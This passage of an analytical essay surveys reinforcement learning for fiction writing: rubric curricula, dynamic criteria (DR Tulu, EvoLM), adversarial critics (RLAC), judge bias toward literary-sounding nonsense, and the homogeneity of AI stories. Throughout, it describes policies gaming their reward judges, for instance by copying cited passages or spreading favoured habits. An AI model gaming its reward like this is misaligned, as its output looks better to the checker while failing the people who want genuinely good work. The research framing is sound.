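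In their writing experiments, Motwani and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly omits criteria, with absolute scores as rewards. It won 65.7% of comparisons on FictionBench, compared with 57.5% for the full static rubric and 55.7% for the curriculum with absolute scores, which follows a planned sequence. On Creative Writing v3, dropout did worse than both, at 55.4%. The obvious next experiment is dropout with pairwise rewards.

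The two studies also suggest different ways to weight the criteria. Rubric Curriculum RL puts half the weight on one criterion. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses in a group differ most. Its score in medicine late in training was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. They suspect that these criteria are often the ones the policy is learning to game. Their version left out some of POW3R's smoothing, so the original might do better. The curriculum's emphasis shifts after 100 steps, which may be why it is harmless.

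### Criteria that follow the policy

A curriculum changes the order in which a rubric's criteria are used, and dropout leaves some of them out, so neither can add a criterion for concision if the rubric lacks one. Some methods therefore add new criteria during training, in response to what the policy is doing.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to search the web and write long research reports. Each prompt starts with criteria that a language model writes after an initial search, and these remain throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all of the policy's responses to the prompt, along with the documents they found, and proposes additional criteria. These can be positive, describing strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover, or negative, describing faults that are becoming more common, including attempts to exploit the reward. For instance, a policy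 rewarded for accurate citations can raise its score by copying passages word for word, and a new criterion can penalize that.

To keep the list short, the algorithm scores all responses on the added criteria and removes any criterion on which every response gets the same score. Of the rest, it keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation, up to a fixed number.

This is attractive for fiction because nobody has to foresee the trick. If four of eight locksmith stories end with a reflection, a model reading them side by side could notice the pattern and add a criterion against it. But on a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight stories have the fault and 0.33 when one does, so a rare fault may not make the list. If all eight stories have it, the standard deviation is zero and the algorithm removes the criterion, so the method can't catch a habit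 that every story already shares.

The method also keeps no record of faults it has corrected. Once no story ends with a reflection, the criterion against such endings no longer distinguishes between stories and is dropped, so the habit can return until the model that writes the criteria detects it again. Exploitation might then come in waves, which would be better than a steady decline but wouldn't prevent the problem. All of this also depends on that model recognizing a closing reflection as a fault. If it shares the policy's bias toward these endings, it may list them as a strength.

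DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks was 53.9 after learning from examples and 65.6 after reinforcement learning, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much larger system. The gain reflects all of the reinforcement learning, which also included rewards for format, searching and citations. The criteria are effective largely because of retrieved documents, which let the judge check claims that the policy made from memory, but a story contains little that can be checked this way.

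*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the model that writes the scoring rubrics. The same model, Qwen3-8B, also writes the responses. It spends 50 steps learning to write better responses under its current rubrics, then 50 steps learning to write better rubrics. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubrics throughout.

A rubric counts as good if it helps this judge prefer the better of two responses. With $J$ as the judge's score from 0 to 1, $a^+$ the better response and $a^-$ the worse one, a rubric $r$ for question $q$ earns

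$$R = 0.7 \, [J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-)] + 0.3 \, F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51. One that reverses the two scores earns 0.09.

No person labels the pairs. Li and colleagues construct them in three ways:

- They pair a current response with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and count the later one as better.
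- They have the model guess which question a response was answering, then answer the guessed question. The new answer counts as worse because it may have drifted off the subject.
- They pair a response that the model wrote with a rubric in view with one that it wrote without, and count the first as better.

The first method could speed up exploitation because it assumes that the policy improves over time, which is false during reward hacking. Suppose closing reflections have spread from 10% of stories to 40% over the last 100 steps. The later story in a pair is then more likely to contain one, so a rubric that rewards reflections will often pick the later story, which the method treats as better. This trains the rubric writer to reward reflections, which in turn trains the policy to write more of them. The second kind of pair offers some protection because it rewards rubrics for checking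 relevance, but a story can fully answer the prompt and still end badly.

Across twelve benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on rubrics by GPT-4.1 and 67.5% with rubrics by the untrained Qwen3-8B. A policy trained with a conventional reward model averaged only 59.7%, although that reward model was far better than the others at picking preferred responses on a standard test. Jia and colleagues' less accurate judge also worked well in training.

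Eleven of the twelve benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge and checkable instructions, and one covers open-ended responses. Li and colleagues observe that the trained rubrics often contain expected intermediate results, so the small judge only has to look for a match. This is a clever way to use a weak judge on mathematics problems, but a story has no intermediate result to match, and adding one to the rubric would prescribe the plot.

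### A critic that looks for the weakest point

In the methods so far, a judge grades every response against the same list of criteria. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to find the most likely fault in each response. An external validator then checks the response for that fault. If the fault is there, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The writer can do well against a good critic only if its responses have no faults, so nobody needs to list every possible fault.

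In one experiment, the writer produced short biographies. The critic picked out a claim that looked false, and the validator compared it with Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact in every biography resulted in 86.7% correct facts and took almost six times as many checks.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the critic has to keep learning by running the same training with a frozen one. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes test cases, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the writer learned to avoid the errors this critic looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. In the biographies, a 4B writer facing the frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right than one facing the trained critic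 (82.5% against 81.7%), but only by saying less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while the writer facing the trained critic averaged 21.6.

This is the clearest evidence that a target that keeps up with the policy can resist exploitation rather than just delay it, at least over the rounds Wu and colleagues tested. But the result depends on the validator. When they replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below the untrained model's.

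The RLAC paper expects its method to extend to stories, which seems optimistic. Some faults in fiction are fairly easy to check. If a locksmith leaves her key in the van and then opens the door with it, a critic can quote both sentences and a language model can probably confirm the contradiction. But if the critic claims that the ending is unearned, the validator's verdict again depends on its own preferences. The critic is then rewarded for finding complaints that the validator will accept, justified or not, and the writer learns to avoid those complaints, so two models would be exploiting the validator instead of one. RLAC might be useful for continuity errors and broken constraints, alongside another reward for everything else.

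### What longer runs would need to show

A longer run could show whether changing the criteria prevents exploitation or only delays it. If it only delays exploitation, readers' preference for the trained stories should still peak and then decline, but later than under a static rubric. With a curriculum, the timing of the peak should also depend on the schedule. If criteria are introduced at 100-step intervals, preference would peak at about step 600 with six criteria and about step 1,300 with 13. If changing the criteria prevents exploitation, preference should level off and remain level well after the last criterion is introduced.

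For fiction, the experiment would train copies of one model for perhaps 4,000 steps at a constant learning rate. All would use pairwise rewards and the same 13 criteria, judge and number of verdicts per pair of stories. One group would have all criteria active throughout, one would add them in a random order, and one would drop a random half at each step. A fourth would start like the second but, once all the criteria had been added, keep rotating the extra weight among them. Each group would need several runs because the two identical medical runs diverged so much. Readers would compare stories from different points in training without knowing which point each story came from.

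Researchers would also need several thousand prompts, with some held back for the readers. With only 200 prompts and one used per step, a run of 1,300 steps would use each prompt six or seven times, and a run of 4,000 steps about 20 times. The policy could then memorize stories that the judge likes.

Researchers should also count specific habits, such as closing reflections, at every checkpoint, because the win rate can stay level while one habit replaces another. If closing reflections disappeared at step 600 and dream endings replaced them by step 900, the curriculum would have changed what the policy exploits without making the judge harder to exploit.

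## Whether readers find the trained writing better

Counting closing reflections would show whether one habit had replaced another, but not whether readers mind either. Many writers who dislike AI fiction object more broadly that good prose often breaks rules, so training towards any scored standard will produce competent but similar stories. According to the newsletter essay *Infinite midwit* from Experimental History, good writing needs something that "can't be quantified or checklisted".

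This objection applies even if the judge is perfectly accurate. Suppose a policy can write a safe locksmith story worth 0.7, or a risky one in which the narrator repeats the same sentence at every door. The repetition works one time in ten, making the story worth 0.95. Otherwise the story is worth 0.4, so risky stories average 0.455. Training could therefore teach the policy to stop writing them, and the best stories would disappear along with the failures. The policy could avoid this by learning which repetitions work, but successes are so rare that it may stop writing risky stories first.

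*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) adds an argument from literary theory. Literary works contain what the philosopher Roman Ingarden called "spots of indeterminacy", gaps that readers fill in for themselves. A model that converges on a single coherent output may leave fewer of them. Story A leaves readers to work out why the locksmith charges the full rate, and a criterion such as "the narrator's motives are clear" would penalize it for that. The paper also notes that stuttering, mishearing and other errors can have aesthetic value, although fine-tuned models typically remove them.

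### Who writes the criteria

Some of this may be due to particular rubrics. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, a companion piece to her essay in The Atlantic, Sun (2026) describes a person who evaluated writing for the data company Scale AI. The job included grading fan fiction on its factuality and counting exclamation marks to assess tone, though a count can't show whether the marks are careless or part of a narrator's voice.

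Sun thinks better-qualified people could write much better criteria. She cites a 2023 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, now a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, who recruited literary agents, professors and graduate writing students. They produced 14 criteria for short stories of the kind The New Yorker publishes, including whether the story's turns are "both surprising and appropriate" and whether it works on more than one level of meaning. In a blind test, experts who used the criteria largely agreed, and they consistently scored models' stories lower than human ones.

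Sun reports that language-model judges also reached a consensus using these criteria, and concludes that a model can already evaluate stories. But models can agree with each other and still disagree with the experts. Criteria like these only partly address the sceptics' objections. "Surprising and appropriate" allows a story to break the rules, but the judge still has to decide whether the surprise is appropriate, so the reward depends on the judge's taste.

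### Nonsense that sounds literary

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested that taste in OpenAI's GPT models, AFP reported in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made the text increasingly far-fetched by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and had the models rate each version out of 10 for literary quality.

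The most extreme versions were nearly meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Over many repetitions, the models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. When Heilig added nonsense to arguments, the models' ratings of those arguments also changed, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025. By March 2026 his tests covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but the work had not yet been peer reviewed. After the first experiment, he noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The phrases could also have entered its training data after he published them. In either case, researchers would need new phrases to test whether the underlying preference had gone.

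Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, replied that people may not be so different, since almost all forms of reasoning have blind spots. But he warned that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight open to exploitation. Reinforcement learning with a language-model judge is one such process. Researchers could test Shevlin's comparison by having readers rate the same texts without knowing their origin. Many readers would probably prefer the plain version, but some might read the dense one as poetry.

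Heilig tested models from only one company, using ratings of a few isolated sentences rather than whole stories. A policy also seldom writes pure nonsense, so training would have little of it to amplify. The greater risk is gradual. Most drafts contain some far-fetched phrases, and if each additional one raises the score slightly, training can add them a few at a time until the prose is hard to read.

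### What a fair comparison requires

Human readers can check a judge's taste only if the comparison doesn't introduce its own errors. One source of error is knowing who wrote a text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews experiments in which readers rated the same article as less meaningful, competent and trustworthy when it was labeled as machine-written. Other researchers found similar effects with paintings and music. Critics who call AI prose lifeless usually know that a machine wrote it, so their verdicts are weaker evidence, though they may still be right.

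Even without a label, readers may recognize a machine's habits and mark the story down. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which expert readers identified AI text with near-perfect accuracy. Researchers should therefore ask readers to guess the author after they choose, and check whether the preference also holds among those who guessed wrong.

Comparisons also need to account for length, because Reddit voters tended to favour longer stories and a trained model often writes more than an untrained one. Giving both models the same word limit helps only if their stories end up about the same length.

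A win rate depends on the comparison text, and a model that improves greatly on a weak starting point can still be far behind a good writer. Suppose a trained model beats its untrained version 70% of the time, and a published author beats the same untrained version 95% of the time. Those rates are odds of 7 to 3 and 19 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the author would beat the trained model about 89% of the time.

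Experts and general readers may also want different things, so a study should report their choices separately. Even within one group, an average can hide disagreement. A 60% preference for the trained stories could mean that every reader slightly prefers them, or that 60% of readers strongly prefer them and the rest strongly prefer the others. If each reader compares 20 pairs, most will choose the trained story about 12 times in the first case, while in the second some will choose it nearly every time and others hardly ever.

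### What readers have chosen so far

Experts have mostly judged the writing of prompted models, which follow instructions without further training on fiction, unfavourably. However, the models in Chakrabarty's 2023 study are several generations old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models. More recent expectations inside the industry were also modest. Sun recounts an October 2025 interview in which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, guessed that even a future GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem".

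Fine-tuned models have done better. In a study by Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, first released in October 2025 and cited by Russell and colleagues, readers preferred text by models trained on copyrighted books to text by expert human writers. This is strong evidence that readers can prefer a model's prose. Fine-tuning to mimic human style also cut the rate at which detectors recognized AI writing from 97% to 3%.

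The result is much weaker evidence for scored rewards, because those models learned from books. It supports training on human writing more than training with rubrics or judges. Russell and colleagues also cite a finding that fine-tuning can make models reproduce passages from copyrighted books word for word. A reader who admires a sentence could be admiring the original author's work, so researchers would have to search for copied passages before crediting the model.

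The evidence on reinforcement learning comes mainly from comparisons between models. The 70.5% preference for Motwani and colleagues' curriculum was over an untrained model, and the blind test of RL-XAR also used an untrained model as its baseline. Fein and colleagues' crowd workers compared machine-written stories with each other. None of these comparisons included human authors, so they don't measure how close the stories came to good human writing.

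### How AI stories differ from published ones

Russell and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, compared models with human authors on a much larger scale, although they measured how the stories were constructed, not whether readers liked them. They took 10,272 short stories from anthologies in Books3, a collection of digitized books with disputed copyright status, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a writing prompt from each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote a total of 51,336 stories from those prompts. The human and AI stories together averaged about 4,750 words. Several of these models now have newer versions, so the results describe models from around the beginning of 2026.

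To find the differences, GPT-5.1 condensed 600 of the stories into structured notes on plot, characters, time and other aspects. It then compared the human and AI versions of each premise and proposed questions that might distinguish them. Russell and colleagues merged the duplicates, which left 304 questions, such as how often, on a scale from 1 to 5, the story jumps across time. Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed closely with people (mean kappa 0.84).

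A classifier using only the 257 features unrelated to prose style scored 93.2% at distinguishing human from AI stories, on a measure that weights both kinds equally. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
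| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Conflict resolves through inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| Explicit words name the emotion | 8% | 29% |
| Story names specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| Narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

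Story B fits the first row because the locksmith explains what the house meant to her. In several other rows, the models seem to follow standard workshop advice more strictly than published authors do. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum includes "show, don't tell" among its criteria, yet human authors name emotions outright more than three times as often as the models do. A judge that rewards describing a tightening chest over using the word "afraid" would push a policy further from published fiction. This gives some support to the sceptics' view that scoring favours writing that is competent but all alike.

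But these differences aren't faults in themselves. About half of the human narrators also explain their themes, and a story may be better without a subplot. GPT-5.1 proposed the questions because they seemed to separate the two kinds of story, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't mean that AI and human stories differ in most respects. The human authors also had an advantage, because the prompts came from their stories, while the models had only a summary of the premise.

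### Sameness within stories and between them

A model can lose variety within a single story, across its own stories, or in comparison with other models. Within stories, Russell and colleagues found that models used fewer subplots and time jumps than human authors. Claude's stories had the flattest progression of events and the most uniform narrative voice. Preference training may contribute to this, but comparing finished models with human authors can't show it, because the models' earlier training could also explain the differences. More direct evidence is limited, but Motwani and colleagues saw repetition under a static rubric, which suggests that a poor reward can make individual stories more monotonous.

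Russell and colleagues represented each story as a list of numbers and measured its distance from the average story from the same source. The mean distance was 33.2 for human stories and 27.4 for a typical model. The human stories were about a fifth more varied by this measure, but they came from many authors, and a single author's stories might be as alike as a single model's. The comparison is still relevant to readers because many people can get their stories from the same model, whereas no single author writes most published fiction.

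Human stories also appeared rarer. About 25% of them were among the rarest tenth of the collection, compared with 7% of AI stories. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Russell and colleagues measured rarity by the distance to a story's 25 nearest neighbours, and the collection had five AI stories for every human one. Even if both kinds were equally varied, the AI stories would have closer neighbours, especially since each AI story's prompt was also given to four other models.

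Training may reduce this kind of variety, but the fall in entropy under Motwani and colleagues' static rubric is only indirect evidence about plots, because a policy could keep its entropy high by describing the same plot in many different words.

Models also resemble each other. In Russell and colleagues' measurements, the average distance between the centres of two models' stories was 4.3, compared with 6.6 between a model's centre and the human one. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, asked how much of the likeness between models comes from giving them the same prompt. He reanalysed the AI stories with 213 of the features, leaving out those on style, setting and the story's relation to its context. His index is

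$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

where $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, and $D_{\text{matched}}$ is the distance when one of them answers a similar but different prompt. An index of 0.4 means that sharing a prompt brings the stories 40% closer together.

The index averaged 0.409, but it fell to 0.250 when Sedaghat Payam kept only the 690 prompts with a very similar counterpart and used that counterpart for the comparison. Sharing a prompt made less difference when the other prompt was similar, which suggests that much of the likeness comes from the prompt's content. The remaining 0.250 could be a tendency of the models, but prompt content may explain some of it too, because the counterparts still differed somewhat from the originals. The comparison also lacks stories by several human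 authors for the same prompts, so it can't show whether people would converge less.

The index also doesn't measure habits that models show on every prompt, which readers would notice first. Suppose $D_{\text{same}}$ is 0.30 and $D_{\text{matched}}$ is 0.50, so the index is 0.40. If we double the number of features by adding ones that every output shares, such as ending with a reflection, both distances halve, to 0.15 and 0.25, and the index is still 0.40.

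Neither study compared models before and after preference training, so it remains unclear why the models resemble one another. The models may have learned from similar texts, from one another's output, or from judges with similar tastes.

### Winning comparisons with the same ending

A model's stories can become more alike even as readers come to like each one more. Sedaghat Payam cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people rated individual stories higher when the writers had AI assistance, but the stories were less diverse as a group. Those stories had human authors, so the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning, but training could have the same effect.

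Suppose an untrained model uses five kinds of endings equally often, and readers prefer one of them, a wry last gesture, over each of the others 60% of the time. Training teaches the model to use that ending in every story. Readers then compare its stories with the untrained model's. In a fifth of the comparisons, both stories have the same kind of ending, and the trained model wins half of those. It wins 60% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 58%, which the researchers report as an improvement.

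Suppose someone reads five stories by the same model. A wry ending scores 7 points the first time and any other ending scores 6, but each repetition of an ending lowers the score by another point. If the trained model always ends wryly, its stories score 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 5. If the untrained model uses five different endings, one of them wry, its stories average 6.2. The untrained model's collection is better for the reader, even though its stories would lose most single comparisons.

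Pairwise rewards can't correct this because the judge only compares stories written to the same prompt. If the locksmith, a beekeeper and a retired pilot all end their stories with the same gesture, the judge can't detect the repetition. Most of the human evaluations have the same limitation, since readers chose between single texts.

### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to reward variety. In a group of four locksmith stories, each story could receive a bonus of up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of the other three that end differently. Suppose three stories have wry endings and quality scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth has a quiet ending and a score of 0.6. On quality alone, the quiet story is 0.125 below the group's mean. With the bonus, the rewards become 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so the quiet story and the two best wry ones are all slightly above the new mean of 0.875.

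Too large a bonus can favor weak writing. If it is worth up to 0.6, the rewards become 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.025. The update then encourages only the quiet story, the weakest of the four. Nonsense would also earn a large bonus, because it resembles nothing else in the group. Restricting the bonus to stories above a minimum quality would help, unless the judge overrates nonsense in the way Heilig found.

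A policy could also learn four endings and use them for every prompt. It would earn the bonus in each group, but anyone who read many of its stories would recognize the endings. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to compare stories across prompts, and some differences between those stories come from the prompts. Sedaghat Payam's index addresses a similar problem by using similar prompts as the baseline.

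What counts as a difference also matters. Sedaghat Payam cites a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant, which found that automated measures of diversity don't always match human judgements, and that changing the settings for sampling words can alter a text's form without changing its meaning much. Similarly, removing clichés in Russell and colleagues' editing experiment left most of the narrative differences in place. A bonus for unusual wording would therefore probably produce the same plots in different words. A bonus based on narrative features would be better, but another model would have to identify those features in every story, and the policy could learn to exploit its mistakes.

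Variety seems to lower quality partly because of how researchers measure quality. In the example with five endings, restoring all of them lowers the average value of a story read on its own from 7 to 6.2, but raises the average in a collection of five from 5 to 6.2. An evaluation based on single comparisons would show only the drop. Quality and variety also don't have to conflict in practice, since Motwani and colleagues' full method did better than the static rubric on both without a bonus for variety.

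### Readers of single stories and readers of collections

To settle the dispute, a study would need readers to judge collections as well as single stories. Researchers could train separate copies of one model on a rubric, on readers' choices, and on readers' choices with a bonus for variety. A fourth copy would learn from published fiction without a scored reward. Professional writers would receive the same prompts and word limit as the models, whereas StoryScope derived its prompts from the human stories.

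One group of readers would see pairs of stories written from the same prompt and choose one from each pair. Another group would read ten stories from each of two sources over several days, then choose which source they would like to read more from. Both groups would include experts and general readers, and none would know who wrote the stories. Each source would need several selections of ten stories, because an unlucky selection could make a varied writer look repetitive.

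The sceptics predict that the copies trained on scored rewards will do well in the pairs and badly in the collections. If so, the copy with the variety bonus would show whether a better reward can fix the problem. If the copy trained on published fiction beat all the others in both tests, the problem would be scoring itself more than what language models can write. The sceptics would be wrong about scored training if its stories beat the professionals' in the pairs and readers still wanted more of them after reading ten.
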